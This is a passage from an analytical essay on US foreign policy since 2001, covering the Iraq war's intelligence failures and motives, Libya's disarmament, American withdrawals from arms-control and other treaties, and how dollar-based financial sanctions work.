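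In October the House voted 296 to 133 and the Senate 77 to 23 to authorize force. In November the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to disarm, and inspectors returned. The United States sought a second resolution, but France and others objected, and it invaded without one on March 20, 2003. Baghdad fell in three weeks.

### What the intelligence claimed

The main intelligence document was a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which the agencies wrote in a hurry because members of Congress demanded one. After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for the weapons. It published its final report, under Charles Duelfer, in the autumn of 2004.

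| | Estimate of October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its program and would probably have a weapon before 2010 if left alone | Saddam ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons and was making more | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; only old leftover shells remained |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile laboratories | Iraq seems to have destroyed its stock in 1991–92 and dropped the program by 1996; the group found no mobile laboratories |
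| Missiles | Iraq was exceeding the permitted range of 150 kilometers | Correct |

Duelfer also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, mainly out of fear of Iran, though his investigators found no written plan. This fits Michael Beckley's argument, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, that governments want nuclear weapons mostly to counter local enemies.

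Ahsan Butt, a political scientist at George Mason University, doubts that the mistakes about Iraq's weapons were honest. *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (Butt 2019) lists claims that officials used despite warnings. Bush's administration said a shipment of 60,000 aluminum tubes was for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the Energy and State departments thought they were for rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories came from a defector, codenamed Curveball, whose German handlers distrusted him. The claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger rested on forged documents. In July 2002, the head of British intelligence reported after a visit to Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

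Yet most American analysts did believe that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, thought nobody could responsibly have concluded that the programs had ended. The nuclear claim was much weaker. State Department analysts dissented from it in the estimate itself, and Butt notes that French, German and Russian intelligence doubted it too. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered all three, so officials could use the widely shared belief about chemical weapons to support a nuclear warning that far fewer experts accepted.

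### Why strike a state that has no program?

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a sensible government could have started this war by mistake. In their account, if each state can see what the others are building, the strong state can threaten to attack any weapons program, so the weak state doesn't waste money on one and peace holds. Peace is at risk when a program can stay hidden until the weapons are ready.

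A simplified version shows how, using the strike condition from the Korean case, in which *L* is the loss if a program succeeds and *C* the expected cost of a war. Let *p* be the chance, in the strong state's judgment, that a hidden program exists. If a war would certainly end any such program, the condition reduces to *p* × *L* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

The weak state knows this. If the strong state never struck without proof, the weak state would be tempted to build in secret. If the strong state always struck, the weak state would have no reason to build, because it would never finish the weapons. But if the weak state never built, the strong state would have no reason to strike, and the weak state would again be tempted to build. Neither side can therefore settle on a predictable course. The weak state sometimes builds, the strong state sometimes strikes without evidence, and the strong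 state's suspicion stays around *C* / *L*. At that level, the share of such strikes that hit a state with no program is 1 − *C* / *L*.

| Expected cost of war, as a share of the loss | Suspicion needed to strike | Strikes that hit a state with no program |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95 in 100 |
| 25% | 25% | 75 in 100 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 in 100 |
| More than 100% | No suspicion is enough | None, because there are no strikes |

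A leader who expects an easy war will therefore fight on thinner evidence, and will more often be wrong. Debs and Monteiro argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, from a 2013 online debate, that American dominance made preventive wars less risky because no other great power would step in, and that the quick victory of 1991 made Iraq in particular look easy to defeat. The September 11 attacks then made officials fear a greater loss, since Iraq might give terrorists a bomb, and trust the agencies responsible for foreseeing such threats less. They cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government should treat a very unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. North Korea had a more advanced weapons program, but its artillery kept the expected harm from a war high.

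The obvious problem with this explanation is the inspections that winter. Suppose officials had put the chance of a hidden nuclear program at 20 percent, and thought inspectors would find it nine times out of ten. If inspectors found nothing, the officials' estimate should have dropped to about 2.4 percent. With *C* at 5 percent of *L*, war made sense at 20 percent but not at 2.4 percent. By Butt's count, inspectors made more than 700 visits to over 500 sites between November and March, and the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. A former senior intelligence official told him that the situation in March was "much more reassuring than the previous fall". Even imperfect inspections help, according to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, because they close off the cheapest places to build weapons and so make a promise not to build them more believable.

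The model can still account for the war if officials thought the inspectors were easy to fool. If they expected inspectors to detect a weapons program only half the time, a search that found nothing would still have left the chance that Iraq had one at 11 percent, above the threshold for war. Four days before the invasion, Cheney did say on television that the head of the IAEA was wrong. But a government that distrusts every reassuring result is no longer learning from the evidence, so the model would explain the government's reasoning without showing that it was justified.

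David Lake of the University of California, San Diego, had already made a broader complaint in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). He accepts that Saddam could not make a believable promise to stay disarmed, but thinks both governments deceived themselves in ways that a theory of rational bargaining leaves out. Saddam avoided proving that he had disarmed because he also wanted to frighten Iran and Iraq's Shia majority. Lake added in the 2013 debate that uncertainty can't have been the problem, because nearly everyone in Washington was sure the weapons existed. Bush's advisers measured success by Saddam's fall and ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterward.

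Debs and Monteiro reply that officials were not certain of either answer, and that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade without causing an invasion. That is a reasonable answer to the first two points, but they have no good answer to the third, because their theory depends so heavily on *C*. In late 2002 Bush's budget director expected the war to cost between $50 billion and $60 billion. By one count, it eventually cost at least thirty times as much. If *C* was 5 percent of *L* on the first estimate, it was more than 100 percent on the second, and no level of suspicion could have justified the war. Washington Monthly raises a related objection, that occupying and democratizing Iraq was part of the plan from the start, which a model of disarmament doesn't explain.

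### Fear, demonstration or ideology?

Melvyn Leffler, a historian at the University of Virginia, gives the most sympathetic account in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023). Relying heavily on interviews with Bush's officials, he argues that they feared another attack, would have blamed themselves for it, and were confident that American power could remove the danger. Letters containing anthrax had killed five Americans in the weeks after September 11, which made biological terrorism seem real. He thinks Bush decided to invade only in January 2003, and until then hoped that the threat of war might be enough to disarm Iraq.

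Fear explains the timing better than anything else, since the United States was just as dominant in 2000 but did not invade. Leffler's dating of the decision is harder to accept. Other scholars Stieb surveys put the decision, or a commitment that amounted to one, anywhere from September 11, 2001, to July 2002, and officials hardly ever debated whether invading was wise. The sources don't settle when the decision was made. In October 2001 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to Bush that they needed to deal with Saddam but could devise a strategy later. Leffler takes the letter as proof that nobody was rushing, while Butt thinks it proves they had already agreed on the goal.

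Butt calls the invasion a "performative war". He argues that the September 11 attacks had damaged America's reputation as a country nobody dared to challenge, and that beating the Taliban was too small a victory to restore it. Iraq was a suitable target because it was weak, had no allies and was hated by American voters. On this view, nothing Saddam offered could have prevented the war, because a peaceful surrender would not have frightened anyone. Butt's best evidence is that Washington turned down Saddam's offer, made through third parties, to let several thousand troops or FBI agents search wherever they liked. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, also told a commander that "we cannot accept surrender". According to Stieb, Butt also quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, as saying on the day of the attacks that the country needed to bomb something else to show it was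 "big and strong".

Bush's decision to go to the United Nations is harder for Butt to explain. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had warned Bush that the UN might solve the problem, "in which case there's no war". If Bush wanted only a demonstration, going there was an odd risk, unless he was confident that Saddam would refuse to comply. Butt concedes that nobody can yet rule out a sincere fear of Iraqi weapons as a motive. Officials may also have turned down Saddam's late offers because they thought he would cheat on any deal, as Debs and Monteiro would expect.

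In a passage Stieb quotes, the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt blame the war on a "small band of neoconservatives" and on groups that lobbied for Israel. Neoconservatives wanted to use American power to spread democracy, and more than twenty of them held senior posts under Bush, including Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense. They had called for Saddam's removal since the 1990s and linked Iraq to terrorism soon after the September 11 attacks. But Bush, Cheney and Rumsfeld made the decision to invade, and Cheney and Rumsfeld had shown little interest in democracy abroad. Butt observes that prewar documents mention a "stable, law abiding Iraq" more often than a democratic one, and that nobody had to push the three men into war. He also doubts that oil was the motive, since Chinese and Russian companies later won Iraqi production contracts.

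Stieb suggests that scholars who stress American dominance explain why the United States targeted Iraq, while those who stress security explain the timing of the war. That seems right, and it allows for several motives within one administration. Bush had probably decided to remove Saddam by the summer of 2002, feared Saddam's weapons, and was too pessimistic about inspections for any result to change his mind. Nearly every explanation also depends on the belief that the United States could overthrow a government of 25 million people at little cost.

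### What the war cost

Military planners gave little thought to what would follow the fighting. When asked about it, the general commanding the Marines in the invasion said, "you shoot the wolf closer to the sled", according to an excerpt from the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Wars End*. Civilian leaders never agreed on the aim. A contributor to a retrospective published by RJISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, finds two incompatible plans, one for a small force that would leave quickly and one for years of nation-building. In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Saddam's party from government jobs. This put hundreds of thousands of men, many of them armed, out of work, and an insurgency and then a civil war followed. American troops left at the end of 2011 but returned in 2014, after Islamic State, a successor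 to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured the city of Mosul.

Nearly 4,500 American troops had died by the end of 2011. Iraqi deaths are much less certain. Iraq Body Count, a British group, counts individual deaths, mainly from press reports, so it misses unreported ones. The Iraqi government and the World Health Organization instead surveyed a sample of households, as did Gilbert Burnham and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2006) and Amy Hagopian and colleagues (*PLOS Medicine*, 2013). The last two studies estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without a war. The Costs of War project at Brown University combines several counts.

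| Source | Period | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | 2003–2011 | Violent deaths, including combatants | About 162,000 |
| Iraqi government and WHO | March 2003–June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 (range 104,000–223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | March 2003–July 2006 | Excess deaths | 655,000 (range 393,000–943,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | 2003–2011 | Excess deaths | 405,000 (range 48,000–751,000) |
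| Costs of War | 2003–2023 | Violent deaths, including combatants | 281,000–315,000 |

Burnham's figure is the outlier, and an American association of pollsters censured him for refusing to disclose details of his method. A total in the hundreds of thousands is about as precise an estimate as the evidence supports.

The Congressional Research Service put spending on the war at about $815 billion through 2014. The Costs of War project, which also counts interest, veterans' care and the later fighting in Syria, puts the total at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, or $2.9 trillion including future care for veterans.

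Iran gained the most from the invasion. Saddam had fought Iran for eight years in the 1980s, and his successors came largely from Shia parties whose leaders had spent years in exile there. Iran also armed militias that killed at least 603 American troops, by the Pentagon's count. According to the US Army's 2019 history of the war, "an emboldened and expansionist Iran" appeared to be the only victor.

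### The lesson of Libya

If the war was meant as a demonstration, Libya looked like its first success. On December 19, 2003, six days after American soldiers captured Saddam, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. His officials had approached British intelligence in March, just before the invasion. A spokesman for the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, said Gaddafi had told Berlusconi that he would do what the Americans wanted because he had seen what happened in Iraq.

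The invasion may have hurried Gaddafi, but he had other reasons to make a deal and was already looking for one. Sanctions had hurt his economy, and he had been trying to end his isolation for years. In 1999 Libyan envoys offered Clinton's officials a deal on chemical weapons, according to Martin Indyk, who took part in the talks. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so Gaddafi knew that they had discovered his nuclear program. He also wasn't giving up much, since many of his centrifuges were still in their crates.

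In return for Muammar Gaddafi's disarmament, the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations two years later. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him in October. That March, North Korea's foreign ministry had said the disarmament deal was a trick to leave Libya defenseless, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West.

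The records of North Korea and Iran don't show that Libya's fate changed either government's course. North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the Iraq invasion and had tested two nuclear devices before Gaddafi fell. Four months after his death, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in exchange for American food aid, although the deal soon collapsed over a rocket launch. Iran went further and accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in 2015, four years after Khamenei's speech. Its insistence on keeping thousands of centrifuges is consistent with having learned from Libya, but it had refused to give up enrichment long before 2011.

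Iran's response to the Iraq war is just as hard to interpret. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in the fall of 2003. Iran may have feared being invaded next, but two other events could also explain the halt. The invasion had removed Saddam Hussein, whose suspected bomb was one reason Iran wanted its own, and Iranian exiles had exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in 2002.

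Libya does show a gap in the bargain that Debs and Monteiro's model implies. Gaddafi let inspectors dismantle his weapons program, which removed any reason for a preventive war, but NATO attacked in 2011 over his assault on a rebellion at home. The United States could offer him sanctions relief in 2003, but it could not promise that no later president would find a different reason to fight him, and by 2011 he had nothing left to deter an attack.

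## Which treaties and institutions did the United States leave, and what did leaving cost?

Governments sign treaties and join international organizations partly because later leaders inherit the obligations, which eases the problem Gaddafi faced. But since the late 1990s, the United States has declined to join or has left many treaties and organizations.

The United States can stay out of a treaty or leave it in four ways, which critics often lump together. It can refuse to join. A president can sign a treaty that the Senate, which must approve it by a two-thirds vote, rejects or never considers. A later president can withdraw the signature, which ends the duty not to undermine the treaty before ratification. Finally, the United States can leave an agreement it has already joined. Only this last decision takes back a promise that other countries may have made concessions to get.

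| Agreement or body | What the United States did | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Failed to ratify | Signed 1996; Senate rejected it in October 1999 | It remains a signatory |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | Failed to ratify | Signed 1998; Bush rejected it in March 2001 | Took effect without it in 2005 |
| Inspection protocol for the ban on biological weapons | Refused to join | July 2001 | Negotiations collapsed |
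| International Criminal Court | Withdrew its signature | Signed December 2000; renounced May 2002 | The court opened in July 2002 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Left | Notice December 2001; effective June 2002 | The treaty ended |
| Iran nuclear deal | Left | May 2018 | Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Left | Notice February 2019; effective August | The treaty ended |
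| Open Skies, which allows observation flights over members' territory | Left | Notice May 2020; effective November | Russia left in 2021 |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Left twice | November 2020 and January 2026 | It had rejoined in February 2021 |
| World Health Organization | Left | Notice July 2020, canceled January 2021; new notice January 2025, effective a year later | Argentina announced its own exit in February 2025 |
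| 66 international bodies | Announced exits | January 2026 | Half or more of the exits depend on waiting periods or on what "leaving" means |

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026, with no treaty to replace it. It isn't in the table because neither country withdrew from it, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021.

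### A treaty against shields

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles. After a 1974 amendment, each side could have one site with up to 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States defended a missile base in North Dakota but shut the site down within months. The treaty barred both countries from building a shield over their whole territory, putting interceptors at sea or in space, or giving the technology to allies. Both governments feared that if one side built a shield, the other would build enough missiles to overwhelm it.

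A small missile defense is almost useless against a full Russian attack, but it might matter against a retaliation weakened by an American first strike. The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If each has a 55 percent chance of success and four are fired at every warhead, the chance of stopping a warhead is 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 percent, assuming failures are independent. So 44 interceptors could stop 10 or 11 warheads. That is less than 1 percent of the 1,550 that New START allowed, but it could be most of the warheads that survived a surprise attack like the one Lieber and Press modeled.

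On December 13, 2001, George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. In the notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and to terrorists, and did not accuse Russia of any violation. The September 11 attacks made leaving easier to defend at home but weren't the reason for it, since Bush had called for moving beyond the treaty in May 2001. He told Americans that the attacks had shown where the real threats came from, although the hijackers had used airliners rather than missiles.

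The danger he described was real but developed slowly. North Korea first tested a missile with intercontinental range in 2017, 13 years after the first interceptors went into their silos.

### Russia's answer in 2002 and in 2018

Vladimir Putin replied within hours in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001). He called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defenses. He said he had turned down repeated American proposals to leave the treaty jointly, and he asked for a binding agreement on deeper nuclear cuts.

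Putin had wanted a treaty on nuclear cuts, and in May 2002 he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty. It would reduce each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, about a third of the existing number (Bleek 2002, *U.S., Russia Sign Treaty Cutting Deployed Nuclear Forces*). Russia had also wanted the treaty to state that American defenses would not undermine Russian missiles (Woolf 2003, *Nuclear Arms Control*), but the final text contains no such statement.

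On June 14, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The treaty, signed in 1993, would have cut each side to 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls the announcement more symbolic than substantive, since START II had never taken effect and the Moscow Treaty set lower limits. Russia's foreign ministry complained that Washington had refused to ratify START II, but the Senate had approved it in 1996. The Senate had not approved the 1997 agreements on missile defense that Russia later made a condition.

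START II's collapse let Russia keep its old multiple-warhead missiles in service instead of building many new single-warhead ones, which made it cheaper to stay level with the United States.

When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Paul Wolfowitz wrote that he had "full confidence" the withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia (in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14*, 2002). Senior Senate Democrats had warned that it would (Dannheisser, *Senior Senate Democrats Criticize Bush ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, 2001). For more than a decade Wolfowitz looked right, as both arsenals shrank and the two countries agreed to New START in 2010.

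On March 1, 2018, Putin presented new strategic weapons that he said Russia was building in response to the American withdrawal. In the speech, annotated in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he argued that Washington had thought Russia too weak and indebted to recover, and so saw no point in considering its opinion. The weapons included Sarmat, a heavy missile that can attack over the South Pole; Avangard, a glider that maneuvers through the atmosphere at up to twenty times the speed of sound; and a cruise missile and a torpedo, both nuclear-powered.

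The history of these weapons only partly supports Putin. CSIS's *Avangard* dates the start of Soviet research on that weapon to the mid-1980s, when Moscow was worried about Ronald Reagan's plan for a space-based shield. Putin denied that the new weapons were Soviet leftovers, but The Moscow Times (2020) reports that Avangard had been in testing since 1990. It also reports that serious investment resumed in 2004, after the treaty ended, and that timing is Putin's best evidence. Sarmat is less clearly tied to the treaty's end because Russia needed to replace an aging Soviet missile anyway, although START II would have banned a missile of that type. Putin also showed off Kinzhal, an air-launched missile whose range of about 2,000 kilometers is far too short to threaten the American mainland from Russia.

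In Arms Control Wonk's *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2019), the arms control scholar Joshua Pollack thought so many systems looked like "overkill", since Putin had said in the same speech that Russia's existing missiles already carried cheap and effective countermeasures. Pollack suggested that rival design bureaus might each have wanted a project, or that Moscow wanted several ways to get past any future missile defense. Another analyst he cites guessed that Putin was trying to draw Washington into talks.

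The withdrawal probably helped Avangard get funding and gave Putin a public justification for the rest. Russian planners also had some reason to worry about what the United States might build later. Bush had described his shield as a limited defense against small attacks, but without the treaty nothing obliged his successors to keep it limited. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome, to protect the country from "peer" adversaries as well.

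### The Iran deal

Leaving the Iran nuclear deal was the clearest case of the United States breaking a commitment. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and disconnected about two-thirds of its centrifuges. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, even though IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the terms his predecessor had accepted let some limits expire and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

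President Obama made the nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment because he had no hope of getting a treaty through the Senate. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after Trump left the deal and then began to exceed them in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, against a limit of 3.67 percent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

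The American case for leaving the INF Treaty was stronger. The White House said that Russia had secretly fielded a missile the treaty banned, and it gave Russia six months to destroy those missiles. NATO allies backed the decision. Leaving also freed the United States to deploy land-based medium-range missiles against China, which was never bound by the treaty. The United States brought a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in April 2024. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

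### Was the United States unusual?

Other countries leave international organizations too. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals by all countries between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year, with no rising trend. More than half of the countries that left eventually returned. About 90 percent of threats to leave were never carried out, often because the threat alone got the country what it wanted. In 2018, for instance, Trump threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, and the United States stayed after winning lower costs.

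The total is about two withdrawals per country. By 2022 the United States had made at least four, from the International Labour Organization in 1977, UNESCO in 1984 and 2018, and the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996. It rejoined UNESCO in 2003 and 2023, and is due to leave it for a third time at the end of 2026. The United States has therefore left more often than average, though it also belongs to more organizations than most countries.

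This comparison leaves out most of the exits that caused the greatest alarm. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only formal organizations with at least three member states and a secretariat, which excludes the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, uses a much wider definition and counts 115 American exits between 1945 and 2020, about three every two years. His list includes funding cuts and even the Senate's vote against the nuclear test ban treaty, which the United States had never joined. The count shows that the American habit of leaving is much older than Trump or unipolarity, but he has no matching count for other countries, so it can't establish that Americans are especially unreliable.

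The list of withdrawals announced in January 2026 was longer than any before it, but less significant than its length suggested. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 31 UN entities and 35 other bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a handful, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, are among the roughly 90 formal organizations to which the United States belongs. A few, including the UN University, have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. The most important is the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved and which is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Trump did not leave the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

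That selection fits one of their general findings, that governments leave when their preferences have moved away from other members'. They also find that declining powers are more likely to leave, because their bargaining position will only get worse. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty doesn't fit the finding about declining powers, since the United States was near the height of its lead in 2002.

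### What the United States joined

The United States also joined some treaties and institutions, which keeps Ikenberry's claim that institutions bind a leader plausible. It helped found the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and completed two major nuclear treaties with Moscow that included inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker evidence for Ikenberry's argument than it seems. It bans chemical weapons and allows inspections on short notice, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023. But Congress had ordered the destruction of most of that stockpile in 1985, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do what the United States had already decided to do. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

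The WTO did make the United States reverse a policy it wanted to keep. In March 2002, three months before the ABM Treaty ended, Bush put tariffs on imported steel. WTO judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003. The ruling allowed the European Union to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and it chose goods from states that mattered in the next election. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. Russia could impose no comparable penalty when the United States left the ABM Treaty. The contrast suggests that institutions constrain a leader more by helping weaker members punish it than by putting its reputation for keeping rules at stake.

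A leader can also weaken an institution without leaving it. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals court, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A country that loses a ruling can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, because the court cannot hear the appeal.

### Did the exits lower trust?

The best statistical evidence is Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023), which compares how often countries ratified agreements with a state before and after it left a treaty. Countries that belonged to the abandoned treaty ratified 7 to 8 percent fewer agreements with that state afterward, relative to countries that had never belonged. Schmidt found no significant effect among the outsiders, who should also have become wary if the state had a general reputation for keeping or breaking its word. He concludes that governments react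 mainly to promises broken to them.

The effect is modest, roughly 92 agreements where there would otherwise have been 100. It may not apply fully to the United States, because Schmidt studied exits by all countries from 1945 to 2010, before any of Trump's. He also covered only multilateral treaties. Partners may punish a superpower less because they need it more, or punish it more because its exits attract more attention, and Schmidt found that attention increases the damage.

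Some later events match his pattern. Five weeks after Trump left the Iran deal, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met him in Singapore to discuss nuclear disarmament. A country's need for protection can also outweigh its experience of American withdrawals. Finland and Sweden belonged to both Open Skies and the Paris Agreement when the United States left them. They still applied to join NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although the alliance's value depends heavily on an American promise to defend its members.

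Foreign governments also have to consider American elections. Surveys cited in Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* found that 67 percent of Republicans supported leaving the Paris Agreement and 80 percent of Democrats opposed leaving. The two parties also split over the Iran deal and the INF Treaty. Presidents need the Senate's consent to join a treaty, but in practice they have left treaties on their own. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that the courts have never settled whether a president may do this, or whether a later one could rejoin without a new Senate vote. Ikenberry expected an open democracy to reassure foreigners by letting them see how it makes decisions, but in this case they could see that a commitment might not survive the next election.

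When Joe Biden tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators demanded a guarantee that no later president would abandon it, as Trump had in 2018. Biden could not give one. The talks also stalled over other issues, including an IAEA investigation and American sanctions on the Revolutionary Guards. Iran kept its advanced centrifuges running during the negotiations, and Trump returned to office in January 2025.

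## How well did financial sanctions work, and did other states find ways around them?

After Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, the European Union forbade its companies to obey the sanctions he restored, but most of the big ones left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project it had signed for only a year earlier. The work was legal in France, but Total could not operate anywhere without dollars, and it said American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing.

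### How a dollar payment reaches New York

Suppose an Indian refinery owes a Brazilian oil company $10 million. Their banks don't hold accounts with each other, but each has a dollar account at a bank in the United States, called its correspondent bank.

1. The refinery asks its Indian bank to pay, and the bank deducts $10 million from the refinery's account.
2. The Indian bank sends an instruction to its correspondent in New York, usually over SWIFT, a messaging network that banks own jointly. SWIFT carries the message but no money.
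3. The correspondent checks the names against the US Treasury's sanctions list and deducts $10 million from the Indian bank's account.
4. It pays the Brazilian bank's correspondent through CHIPS, a private clearing house in New York, or through a system that the Federal Reserve runs.
5. That correspondent adds the money to the Brazilian bank's account, and the Brazilian bank pays the oil company.

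The dollars stayed in the United States, moving between accounts in New York, so American law applies to the transfer even though the buyer and seller are foreign. If the correspondent bank finds a name on the sanctions list, it may have to freeze the money. *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* explains that the owner keeps legal title to frozen funds but cannot use them without permission.

Foreign banks that try to hide a sanctioned client from their U.S. correspondent bank can be prosecuted for causing that bank to break the law. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and paid almost $9 billion for moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Its staff had removed names from payment messages so that banks in New York would not notice the clients. French officials protested that the payments had been legal in Europe.

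Secondary sanctions punish foreign firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when no payment is made in dollars. The Treasury can warn a bank in Seoul that it will lose its American correspondent accounts if it handles Iranian business in any currency. Few large banks would risk that for one small market.

### Watching and blocking

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that nobody designed the global financial network as a weapon. Each bank that joins makes the network more useful to the next one, and most of the traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (which they call the *panopticon effect*) and can cut others off from the hub (the *chokepoint effect*).

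Their main example is SWIFT, a messaging system that banks founded in 1973, partly because they feared depending on one owned by a single New York bank. They put its headquarters near Brussels. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records and SWIFT complied. It kept a duplicate set in a data center in Virginia, which made refusal harder. American officials secretly searched the data for terrorist financing until the *New York Times* revealed the program in 2006.

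The United States and the EU used SWIFT as a chokepoint against Iran. In February 2012 a Senate committee backed a bill that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT itself, and in March the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks it had blacklisted. Farrell and Newman thought the United States might have struggled to cut off the banks against united European opposition, since SWIFT is a Belgian company. But in November 2018 SWIFT dropped Iranian banks again under American pressure, despite EU opposition, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The banks that own SWIFT need dollars, so the United States may depend less on European consent than Farrell and Newman supposed.

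### From Iraq to Russia

The largest sanctions program of the 1990s was enforced mostly at ports and borders. In August 1990 the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, and Iraq could sell oil to pay for food and medicine only from late 1996. In 1999 UNICEF estimated, from a survey carried out with the Iraqi government, that about 500,000 more young children had died since 1991 than earlier trends would have predicted. Surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall found no such jump in child deaths, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that his government had manipulated the data. UNICEF's estimate is therefore unreliable, but the hardship was real. Incomes collapsed, and two successive heads of the UN relief program resigned in protest. The outcry led many governments to favor sanctions on named people and companies.

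The Treasury has said that sanctions became a "tool of first resort" after 2001. Even a warning could have an effect. In September 2005, the Treasury proposed to cut off Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that handled North Korean money, from the US financial system. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and banks elsewhere dropped North Korean clients before any rule took effect. Macau froze about $25 million of North Korean funds. North Korea refused to continue nuclear talks until it got the money back, and it tested its first nuclear device in the meantime.

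The Treasury's list of sanctioned parties grew from 912 in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions*. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023) counts 2,275 additions in 2022, three-quarters of them connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

| Case | Main measures | Economic effect | What the target did |
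|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012–15 | Washington threatened foreign banks that paid for Iranian oil; the EU stopped buying it and ordered SWIFT to cut off banks | Oil exports fell by more than half | Accepted limits on enrichment in 2015 |
| Iran, 2018–20 | The United States acted alone, with secondary sanctions | Oil exports fell further, for a time below 500,000 barrels a day | Began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
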